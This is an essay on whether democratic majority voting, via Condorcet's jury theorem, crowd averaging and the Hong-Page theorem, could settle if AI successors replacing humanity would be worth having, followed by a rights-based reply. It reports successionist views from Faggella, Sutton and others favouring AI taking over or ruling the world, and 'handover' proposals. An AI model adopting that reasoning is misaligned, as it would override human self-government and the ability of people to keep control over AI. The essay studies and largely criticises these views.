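# Can a majority vote establish whether AI successors would be worth having?

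## The question put to the vote and the claim that majorities can answer it

AI successionism is the view that advanced AI could be a worthy successor to humanity, and that people should welcome its taking over the world. An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that would replace humanity as the world's main inhabitants or rulers. Successionists often base their view on a claim about the successors' worth, meaning how good it would be that they exist and live as they would. This is judged impartially, so a benefit to a machine counts as much as the same benefit to a human.

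If the claim that AI successors would be worth having is simply true or false, some ways of finding out should be better than others. One old way is to ask many people and count their answers. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem, a result on how a group's chance of being right depends on its size and its members. It implies that when many fairly reliable judges vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority's answer is very reliable. Political theorists later built a defence of democracy on this result. The issue here is whether the same reasoning could establish the claim about AI successors, and what would follow if it did.

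### The successionist view and its holders

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella asked them to picture consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and bring about kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, humans should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would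 be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Faggella held an earlier symposium under the same name in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The Center for Genetics and Society excerpts *WIRED*'s account of it, which includes his definition: the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, not humans, decide where life goes from here.

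Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning (a method by which machines learn from trial and reward), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends embracing it with courage and pride. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises a speech in which Sutton gave four tenets for thinking realistically about AI: the world has no global consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass the present human level, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. Someone could accept all four forecasts and still think the outcome dreadful. Sutton has also made moral claims. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the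 future of AI alignment?*, he told a Toronto audience that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise.

A third line of thought treats AIs as offspring. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to the view, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines "our progeny" and "mind children". Of the three, only Faggella's depends mainly on how good the successors would be, so a vote about their worth bears directly on his case and much less on Sutton's forecast or the claim that AIs are our heirs.

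It is hard to say how many people think this way. In the essay *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that successionism does not seem common even in San Francisco's AI circles, but reports overhearing people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Some of those who entertain the idea are powerful. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In October 2026 Musk himself wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, records that many readers took Musk's remark as an endorsement of replacement.

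The word "successor" also has more than one meaning. Some guests at the New York symposium were transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species and hope to keep some version of it going. A biologist there wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a large group who also want posthumans to supplant the human species, but who reject successionism because they want to become those posthumans themselves. A voter might well approve of successors that began as human minds and reject successors with no human past, or the reverse.

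Humans could also survive under AI rule, having entrusted the direction of their future to AI. Critics call this "handoverism". The research group Forethought defends a version of it, arguing that the danger lies in the wrong kind of handoff and that the right kind should be the goal. Company figures have mostly disowned the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists several who have, but complains that AI leaders have no better plan and fall back on talk of "doing something democratic". One of those leaders, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, says his essays constantly stress "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and that nobody would if given the chance.

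### Three questions a ballot might contain

Anyone drafting a ballot on AI successors would have to choose among three questions that the debate tends to conflate.

The narrowest question, the value question, is whether these AI successors would be valuable. A voter who answers yes thinks it would be good for them to exist, perhaps because they would be conscious and happy, or wise, or capable of things no human can do. That voter need not think they would be better than humans, or that humans should make way for them, since it might be good to have both.

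The comparison question is whether a world with the successors in humanity's place would be better than a world with humanity still in it. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, disputes a similar claim from the philosophical literature on human enhancement, that people should become posthuman because posthumanity would be a better state than present humanity. Vaccari names this the "Posthuman Beneficence Argument". The answer to a comparison also depends on the alternative. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, people would do well to try to build a worthy AI successor. But it rejects choosing such a successor over a future in which humanity's actual descendants spread across the planets, even if that future came more slowly and held less total value. The same successors could therefore be better than an empty universe but worse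 than a thriving human one, and if a ballot did not name the alternative, voters would be answering different questions.

The last question is whether anyone may replace humanity. This is separate from the question of worth, because replacement is something that some agents do to others, while worth is a feature of the beings who come afterwards. Faggella's wording blurs this distinction. In *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, an interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, he introduces a series on the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A being can have great worth without deserving to take somebody else's place. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, writing that elevates the moral status of AIs often avoids asking who has the right to decide, and whether replacement should go ahead if living humans do not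 agree to it.

*Alignment and succession* describes a hypothetical case in which the question of permission hardly arises. Someone in the future comes to know a later version of Anthropic's model Claude, finds it more compassionate and intelligent than themselves or any child they might have, and lets it carry on as their descendant instead of having biological children. That person gives up only their own line. A referendum would decide the fate of everyone's line, including the lines of those who voted no, so AI successors could be worth having even if a majority had no right to impose them.

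The wording of the question can also blur two claims that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* distinguishes. Many people might accept the modest claim that "some form of succession may happen and even be desirable." It is far bolder to claim that "the forms of succession likely to happen unless someone prevents them are good," and a majority for the modest claim would be no evidence for this one. The question would have a definite answer only if it described particular successors, how they would live, and what would happen otherwise.

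### What epistemic democrats claim

Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic decisions deserve trust or obedience at least partly because they tend to be correct. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) traces the modern form of this view to the 1980s. The political scientist William Riker had argued that voting results are too unstable and ambiguous to express any popular will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn answered that a vote can be evidence of the popular will without constituting it.

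The philosopher Joshua Cohen, who took part in the same exchange, described three elements of this view of voting. First, there is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on current consensus or the outcome of any vote. Second, voters express beliefs about what meets that standard, not their personal preferences. Third, they adjust those beliefs partly in response to what others believe.

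Cohen's first element is what later writers call a procedure-independent standard, a standard of correctness that holds however the vote turns out. In a criminal trial, for example, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and even a unanimous jury cannot change which. By contrast, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the question of where to build a ballpark as an example of a choice that people's preferences ought to settle. If most residents want it by the river, there is no further fact about the proper site that they might have missed. The epistemic argument works only if the worth of AI successors is like the defendant's guilt, a fact that voters can get wrong.

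Cohen's condition on what voters express also matters for the ballot. Faggella defines a worthy successor by what you would "gladly prefer", but a preference is the wrong thing to count. Someone may vote yes because the prospect of vast new minds thrills them, or no because they want their grandchildren to inherit the earth. Both are understandable reasons for wanting an outcome, but a tally of such votes would measure how popular the successors are, and a result about reliable judges doesn't apply to popularity. Voters would have to report what they believe about the successors' worth, even when they dislike the answer.

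Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano hold different forms of a rival view, that fairness alone justifies majority rule. On this view, when people disagree, counting their votes equally respects each person's judgment. If fairness is the only merit of majority rule, a vote on AI successors might be a decent way to choose a policy, but its result would give nobody a reason to change their mind about what the successors are worth.

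The political theorist Landemore, an epistemic democrat, writes in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* that where there is a right answer, the reason to embrace a majority's decision is that it is more likely to be accurate than the minority's prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls jury theorems the "technical core" of epistemic arguments for democracy, since they explain how a crowd could be much more accurate than its individual members.

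### The argument in four steps

No author appears to have applied a jury theorem to AI succession directly. The argument assembled here takes its subject from the succession debate and its reasoning from democratic theory:

1. There is a fact about the worth of the AI successors in question, and it holds whatever anyone thinks and however the vote goes.
2. Voters are more likely than not to judge that fact correctly, and their judgments are independent enough that their errors do not all fall on the same side.
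3. So the majority in a large vote is very probably right about the successors' worth.
4. So the majority's verdict should bind everyone, including those who voted the other way.

Step 1 supplies the procedure-independent standard. Step 2 contains two conditions that the jury theorems make precise. One is competence, the probability that a voter judges the question correctly. The other is independence, which holds when whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Given those conditions, step 3 follows mathematically, but only as a claim of high probability. In *Jury theorems*, Spiekermann accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but rejects as untenable the stronger thesis that huge groups become practically infallible.

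Step 4 differs in kind because it moves from what people should believe to what they must accept. An early version of this move comes from Rousseau, who held that when an assembly votes on whether a law fits the general will, the outvoted citizen learns from the count that he was mistaken. Schwartzberg reports that many epistemic democrats today hold a similar view, that democratic decisions rightly oblige people because those decisions are likely to be correct. The step also leaves open what the verdict obliges people to do. A verdict that the successors would be valuable could oblige dissenters to treat that as settled for public purposes without obliging them to hand over the world.

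The argument favours neither answer. Samuel, in Vox, expects the average person to find the symposium's conclusions repugnant. If the steps hold, a large majority against the successors would be strong evidence that they lack the worth their advocates see in them. A successionist who appealed to a vote would have to be ready to conclude from a loss that the New York symposium had been wrong. An opponent of succession who appealed to a vote would run the same risk.

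## The case for trusting a majority verdict on AI successors

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose that people vote on whether the world would be better with certain AI successors in humanity's place, and that one of the two answers is correct. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing the correct answer, and that the voters' judgments are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as that number grows.

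The exact probability comes from a binomial formula, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give for a group of n voters. The chance that exactly k of them are right is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ multiplied by C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k people out of n. A majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 people are right, so the formula adds up the chances from there to n:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

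If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one voter.

The law of large numbers explains why big groups do so much better. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, tails may easily lead after ten tosses, but after a million the share of heads will almost certainly be very close to 51 per cent, and so above half. Independent voters who are each right with probability p behave the same way. As their number grows, the share who are right settles near p, which is a majority if p is above one half.

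Under these premises, adding two voters to an odd-numbered group always makes its majority more likely to be right. The newcomers can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to overturn a mistaken majority as a correct one, and this ratio is greater than 1 whenever p is above one half.

The table gives the probability of a correct majority for three levels of competence, worked out from the formula.

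| Number of voters | Each right 49% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1,001 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |

*The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) gives different figures for the chance that a majority is right when each voter is right 51 per cent of the time: 69 per cent for 1,000 voters and 99.97 per cent for 10,000. The first figure is too low and the second too high. The paper's broader point still holds, since with 100,001 such voters the chance of a wrong majority is about one in eight billion.

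As the left-hand column shows, when p is below one half, each added voter makes the majority less reliable, and a very large electorate is almost certain to choose the wrong answer. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, calls jury theorems "two-edged" for this reason. The difference between 49 and 51 per cent would be undetectable in any single voter, but it would determine whether a national referendum on AI successors was almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

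Hawthorne uses a version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how far the count should move someone on the losing side. In the simplest case, each voter has the same probability p of being right whichever answer is true. Each vote for an option then multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so only the size of the lead matters. If p is 0.51, a lead of 100 votes multiplies the odds by about 55. A sceptic who had given the successors a 10 per cent chance of being the better option should raise that to about 86 per cent if they won by 100 votes.

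Goodin and Estlund find it embarrassing that a lead of 10,000 votes counts for as much among 100 billion voters as among 100,000. They suggest inferring voters' competence from the result instead. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40 and the theorem's premises hold, the average voter's competence must be close to either 60 or 40 per cent. Anyone who thinks their fellow citizens' competence is unlikely to be as low as 40 per cent then has a reason to trust the majority. A split of 50.1 to 49.9 gives much less reassurance, because 49.9 per cent is an entirely believable level of competence.

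### Unequal voters and more than two options

The theorem can hold even when some voters are better judges than others, as is the case with real voters. Bernard Grofman, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld were among those who showed that the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows, if average competence exceeds one half by some fixed amount. Arrhenius and Markström add that a large group of unequally competent voters does at least as well as a group of equally competent voters with the same average. Three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time form a correct majority with probability 0.784. If two are always right and the third is right only 10 per cent of the time, the average is still 70 per cent, but the majority is always right.

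This gives the epistemic democrat a much easier claim to defend. Suppose 98 per cent of voters know nothing about the worth of AI successors and guess, while the other 2 per cent know the answer. The average competence is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. The guesses roughly cancel out, the informed votes all fall on one side, and 10,001 such voters produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. This works only if the uninformed voters guess at random, with no shared leaning towards the wrong answer. However, votes need not be completely independent. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average correlation between voters fades as the population grows.

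When some voters are more reliable than others, one of the theorem's two conclusions does not always hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger group need not be more reliable than a smaller one if the people who join are worse judges than those already there. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time decides by majority with two people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the group is right only about 75 per cent of the time. But enough weaker judges can match the expert, since a majority vote among about 160 independent voters at 55 per cent is as reliable as the expert alone.

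A ballot could also offer more than two answers, for instance that the world with the successors would be better, worse or about equally good. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but need not be right more than half the time. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, most votes will be mistaken. The correct answer will still come first in a vote of 1,001 people more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because the mistaken votes are split between the two wrong answers.

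### Asking how valuable the successors would be

The value question is how good it would be for the successors to exist, and "yes" or "no" is a crude answer. Voters could instead rate the successors' worth with a number or a grade, and the group's verdict would be the average or median rating.

The classic example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, of which 787 were usable. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, took the median, the middle guess when all are listed in order, reasoning that a majority of voters would reject any other guess as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected these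 figures to 1,208 and 1,197 pounds, so the median was off by less than one per cent. The mean of the guesses equalled the ox's true weight.

Galton supposed that the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle and estimated carcass weights for a living. If he was right, the ox competition is a poor model for a vote on AI successors, since nobody has had practice at judging them. Galton also noted that passion and oratory had no influence on the guesses and that the hope of a prize made people try hard, whereas a referendum on replacing humanity would involve a lot of passion and oratory and offer no prize for accuracy.

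One fact about averages holds for any crowd, however ignorant. Let G be the true value, gᵢ the estimate of person i, and ḡ the average of all the estimates. Then

(ḡ − G)² = average of (gᵢ − G)² − average of (gᵢ − ḡ)²

When a crowd's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals their average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's estimate. The proof starts with each person's error, which is the gap between their estimate and the crowd's plus the gap between the crowd's estimate and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. The social scientist Scott Page named the result the diversity prediction theorem.

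Suppose the successors' true worth is 60 on a scale of 100 and three people say 40, 70 and 85. Their average is 65, so the crowd's squared error is 25. This equals the average individual squared error, 375, minus the diversity of the guesses, 350, which is their average squared distance from 65. Since diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error. This gives epistemic democrats a guarantee that doesn't depend on the members' competence or independence. Anyone who would otherwise leave the judgment to a member picked at random can expect an equal or smaller squared error from the group's average.

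This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because more disagreement can make a crowd less accurate. If the person who said 85 says 100 instead, diversity rises from 350 to 600, but the crowd's estimate moves to 70 and its error doubles from 5 points to 10. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, used decades of forecasts by professional economists to test the popular belief that diversity makes crowds more accurate. More diverse sets of forecasts tended to have larger crowd errors. The crowd beat every one of its members in fewer than 2 per cent of cases and most of them in fewer than 70 per cent. In one case about 85 per cent of the forecasters did better than their average. The average approaches the truth as the crowd grows only if individual errors are centred on the truth, and averaging would not remove a shared tendency to rate AI minds too low.

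Grading demands less of voters. Morreau (2020), in *Democracy without Enlightenment*, proves a jury theorem for groups that grade something on an ordered scale, such as "worthless" to "superb", and adopt the median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem assumes that voters grade independently and with the same probabilities, and that their bias (the difference between the probability of grading too high and the probability of grading too low) is smaller than their chance of giving exactly the right grade. Under those conditions, the probability that the median grade is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

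The condition on bias means that a voter must be less than 50 per cent likely to grade too high and less than 50 per cent likely to grade too low. In a big group, fewer than half the grades will then lie above the right one and fewer than half below it, so the middle grade will be the right one. Suppose each voter gives the right grade only 10 per cent of the time, grades too high 48 per cent of the time and too low 42 per cent. The bias is 6 points, which is less than the 10 per cent chance of a right grade, so the condition is met. The median is right about 90 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 10,001. *Computational Social Choice Seminar, Michael Morreau* (2018), an ILLC seminar abstract, concludes that a large group can be almost certain to judge correctly even when its members are "vanishingly unlikely" to do so alone.

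Collective grading is probably the best tool an epistemic democrat has for the value question, but it works least well for the successors that interest successionists most. Faggella's worthy successor, with kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, would belong at the top of the scale. When the right grade is the highest one, all errors are too low, and the condition on bias requires each voter to be right more than half the time, as Condorcet's theorem does. Voters must also mean roughly the same thing by each grade. *The wisdom of collective grading* cites earlier work by Morreau, who argued that collective judgments can be unsound when people set different thresholds for the same word. One person might call any contented mind a "good" AI successor, while another might require it to surpass everything humans have achieved.

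### Cognitive diversity and the Hong-Page theorem

Hélène Landemore's case for democracy rests on both majority voting and deliberation, in which people improve one another's answers before they vote. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes her argument at length. She holds that groups solve problems better when their members approach the world with different mental models, and that this cognitive diversity matters more than individual ability. She argues that nobody can choose the useful perspectives in advance, because nobody can predict which political problems will arise, so the easiest way to get them is to include everyone.

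Her main support is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, a problem is a set of possible answers that differ in value, and a problem solver is a rule for moving from one answer to another. Solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none can improve the answer. Romaniega gives an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in rising order of value. The first solver can turn a into b and c into d, the second can only turn b into c, and the third can only turn a into b. The first solver has the best average result, but even a hundred copies of it cannot improve b. The first and second solvers together go from b to c to d.

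Hong and Page's theorem is, roughly, that a large enough random group of solvers outperforms an equally large group of the best individual solvers. This requires that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that no solver succeeds from every starting point, and that for every answer short of the best, at least one solver can improve it. In their simulation of 6,840 solvers, ten picked at random beat the ten best. Landemore concluded from this that a random group of people who think differently can be better than "a bunch of Einsteins".

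The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Its conditions already settle the comparison, because they ensure that all the solvers together always find the best answer and that the best solver alone sometimes does not. The original statement was also false, because it left out the condition that no two answers have equal value. The theorem's "best" group also consists of identical copies of one solver. Thompson illustrates this with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. A group chosen by fifty rolls will very probably include all six, while a group made of the best fifty results from 10,000 rolls will very probably be fifty copies of the best solver. The first group unsurprisingly wins, but the result has no bearing on a real choice between experts and ordinary people, because real experts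 are not copies of each other.

The simulation does not have that flaw, since its ten best solvers differed from one another. Thompson reproduced the result but disputes that diversity caused the random groups' success. If it had, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible should have done even better, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concludes from this that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had long known about.

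Page replied that Thompson's counterexample to the original theorem broke a condition stated in his book, that some solvers can always find an answer of higher value. Romaniega found that the book states a weaker condition, which the counterexample satisfies. A more promising defence is to set the theorem aside and explain why the random groups won. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* identifies two causes. A varied group explores in more directions, and the best individual performers tend to resemble each other because the good search strategies are similar for most problems. The claim that random groups have the advantage when a problem has many false summits and many possible ways to search is modest and believable, and it does not depend on clones.

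Ability still matters a great deal. Romaniega makes small changes to the assumptions of the same framework and proves a rival theorem, in which a more able group beats a more diverse one. Romaniega also argues that a corrected version of Landemore's reasoning would favour admitting only people above some threshold of ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity more important when people estimate a quantity and ability more important when they solve hard technical problems. A judgment about AI successors involves both kinds of task. Deciding whether a given system is conscious looks at least partly like a hard technical problem, while judging the overall worth of a population of such systems is closer to estimating a quantity.

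The model also fits the successor question badly because its solvers all rank the answers identically and recognise the best one once somebody finds it. People who disagree about AI successors often disagree about the ranking itself. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, and someone who values human traditions for their own sake could deliberate for years without either agreeing that the other's answer was an improvement. Landemore's argument can still give us a reason to be wary of narrow groups, whose members are likely to overlook the same considerations.

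### The alternative to a vote

That warning supports a comparative argument, which may be the epistemic democrat's best. Majorities make mistakes, but if the public does not judge the worth of AI successors, some smaller group will, most obviously the people who develop advanced AI. To defend a public vote, a democrat only has to show that it would be more reliable than such a group's judgment.

Developers have a stake in the answer, because a finding that AI successors would be worth having flatters their life's work and may raise the value of their companies, while the opposite finding could harm both. They are also likely to share an outlook. People who find the project repellent seldom apply to join it, and those who do join read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individual judgments coincide when a group has no diversity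 at all, so further members add nothing.

A shared outlook can make a group of experts much less reliable. If nine developers judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Matching them takes some 4,100 independent voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the rate assumed for the public. If the developers think so alike that they are always right or wrong together, the nine are no better than one, and about 690 of those voters are enough. A shared stake is worse, because it can make the typical developer more likely than not to overrate the successors. Adding more such developers would then only make the majority more likely to overrate them.

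But the public has a stake too, because every voter is human and humans would lose their place in the world if they were replaced. If developers lean towards the successors, the electorate may lean against them, and a bias that nearly all voters share will not cancel out. The public is far more varied than the developers in age, work and religion, so its other errors are more likely to offset each other, but this variety gives a referendum no advantage on the one interest that all humans share.

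Developers also know more about the systems and have more time to study them. Arrhenius and Markström model a committee with a fixed budget of study time, whose members start at 50 per cent competence and improve steadily as they learn. One person who uses the whole budget does better than three who divide it, unless the three each learn more than twice as fast as the person working alone. To do better whatever the size of the budget, they must learn more than three times as fast. In a referendum, each voter adds their own study time, but many would spend only a few minutes. A small body that studied the question for a year could well judge it better than a referendum would, if its members were competent and did not all think alike.

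Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people shut out could reasonably object to being ruled by the rest. His point is especially strong here because an engineer's record shows whether the systems they built work, but is weak evidence of skill at weighing the worth of a machine civilisation against a human one. Developers can still inform the voters without deciding for them. They could testify about what the systems are and how they behave, as expert witnesses do in court, and take questions from people who have nothing to gain from their answers.

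## The reply that replacement is a matter of rights

Suppose the public hears the developers testify, and a large majority votes, correctly, that the world would be better with the AI successors in humanity's place. Someone who believes in rights can accept that verdict and still deny that anyone may replace humanity. A right here is a claim that others must respect even when overriding it would produce more value. If living people have a right not to be killed, deprived of self-government or prevented from having children, they keep that right however good the successors would be.

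### A happier replacement

Suppose an island can feed exactly a hundred people. Ruth, one of them, is fifty and fairly content. A couple on the island want a child, who would live longer and far more happily than Ruth will, but they can have the child only if Ruth dies or moves to a barren rock offshore, where she would survive alone. Suppose also that the child would gain more than Ruth would lose, even after counting everyone else's grief. Judged impartially, the island would be better with the child in Ruth's place, but few people would conclude that the couple may kill her or force her onto the rock. Even if the other ninety-nine islanders all voted that the child would be happier, and were right, the vote would not entitle them to get rid of Ruth.

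The inference needs a further premise linking the value of an outcome to the permissibility of bringing it about. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) states such a premise explicitly when discussing antinatalism, which it defines as the view that human extinction would be a better outcome than long survival. To conclude that choosing extinction would also be obligatory, Roberts has to accept, "for the moment", a close connection between how good outcomes are and how we should judge the choices that produce them. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* quotes a similar step from Derek Shiller, who assumes that artificial minds would live significantly better lives than humans and concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. Engineering an extinction could mean anything from encouraging smaller families to mass killing. Ruth's case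 is a counterexample to any version of the premise that would permit the killing.

A successionist might say that the island would not be better without Ruth, because people would live in fear of being next. That can be true, but it makes the wrong depend on the neighbours' fear, although the couple would be wronging Ruth herself. A better answer is that the couple would gain one happy child, whereas AI successors might number in the trillions. Many people who believe in rights think that a right can give way when enough is at stake. Defenders of the rights view therefore have to explain which gains can override a right.

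### Dworkin on rights and majorities

Ronald Dworkin gave a classic account of this in his New York Review of Books essay "Taking Rights Seriously". Haworth (1979) summarises the thesis of Dworkin's later book of the same name as the claim that people's most fundamental rights protect certain actions from interference even if a majority would prefer to prohibit them.

Dworkin distinguishes a weak sense of "right" from a strong one. A captured soldier has a right to try to escape in the weak sense. He does nothing wrong by trying, but his captors do nothing wrong by stopping him. A gambler has a right to spend her own money in the strong sense. Even if she ought to spend it on something better, it would be wrong for other people to interfere, at least without some special justification. Only a strong right protects people against a majority. If humans had only a weak right to resist replacement,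 successionists might do nothing wrong by overcoming their resistance.

Dworkin thinks a net benefit to the community is enough to justify most laws. For example, New York may stop motorists driving up Lexington Avenue if the gain to the many outweighs the inconvenience to the few. But if someone has a right in the strong sense, this kind of justification is not enough. A government would do wrong to abolish free speech even if it believed the majority would be better off with less of it, and passing a law would not change that. The usual argument for AI successors, that they would bring about much more value than humans can, has the same form as the argument for the Lexington Avenue rule.

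Dworkin argues that if the majority had a right to shape the future as it wishes, and that right could defeat individual rights, there would be no individual rights left. He counts something as a competing right only if a person could demand it on their own account, whether or not a majority joined in. Nobody who voted yes could demand, as an individual, that the neighbours make way for machines. An AI system that already existed and had moral standing might have a right not to be deleted or enslaved, and a government would have to weigh that right against human ones. But that right would not entitle the system to take somebody else's place.

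Dworkin allows exceptions. A government may override a right to protect the rights of others, to prevent a catastrophe, or perhaps to obtain "a clear and major public benefit", though he adds that anyone who accepts this last ground is treating the right as less than fundamental. The last ground gives the successionist the best argument, since a galaxy full of blissful minds would be a major benefit if anything would. Dworkin would object that such gains are speculative, and that an emergency must be genuine before it can justify overriding a right. If a jury theorem applied, a large vote could answer much of that objection by making the gain nearly certain. But there would still be no emergency, because declining to build the successors puts nobody in danger. And overriding the right to life for the sake of a benefit would mean treating it as less than fundamental, when it is about as fundamental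 as any right.

### The rights at stake

The simplest objection to replacement is that it might kill people. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the physical and psychological harms to existing people can make it wrong.

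Her argument uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As Finneron-Burns explains, the only reasons that count for or against a principle are personal ones, those about its effects on someone's well-being, rights, fair treatment or ability to live a self-governed, meaningful life. Impersonal reasons, such as the total amount of happiness in the world, cannot count on their own. The successors' worth is an impersonal reason, so it cannot justify a principle that lets people kill humans to make room for the successors. The theory also prevents humanity's defenders from objecting that civilisation would end or that future generations would never exist. They can object only on behalf of particular people, such as someone whose life's work would lose its point if no humans came afterwards.

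Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people who might never exist can have claims too. They follow Derek Parfit, who held that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we could create someone who would be glad to be alive but don't, we fail to do something that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek are writing about future humans, but if their reasoning works, it should also cover a conscious machine that would enjoy its life. Trillions of possible successors might then have a complaint against humanity if it refused to create them.

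Scanlon's theory limits what those complaints could achieve. Under what Beard and Kaczmarek call the Individualist Restriction, only the objections of individuals, taken one at a time, count against a principle, so the complaints of a trillion uncreated minds can't be added together. Each mind could complain of missing a good life, but that complaint would have to be compared with the complaint of a living person whom the successors' makers proposed to kill. Beard and Kaczmarek deny that possible people's claims must be equivalent to those of existing people. The living person's complaint is surely stronger, as Ruth's was.

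A handover could also leave everybody alive and comfortable but ruled by AI successors, which would threaten self-government. Rost (2026) discusses self-government under superintelligent rulers in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another when it has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily with the other, even if it never uses that power. By this standard, even a perfectly kind AI ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

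Rost notes that delegating power to unelected bodies such as central banks works because the public or its representatives can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Humans might be unable to do any of this with a ruler far more capable than they are, which weakens any argument by a majority that a handover to AI would be one more delegation. A majority that voted for a permanent handover would be exercising self-government to end it for everyone else, including children too young to vote.

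The right to have children is mainly a right against interference. Forced sterilisation would violate it even if nobody died and the successors were excellent. But the right doesn't entitle anyone to demand that other people have children, even to keep their community going. If everyone else chose childlessness, the last willing parents would raise a child with no peers, which would be a serious loss but not a violation of their rights.

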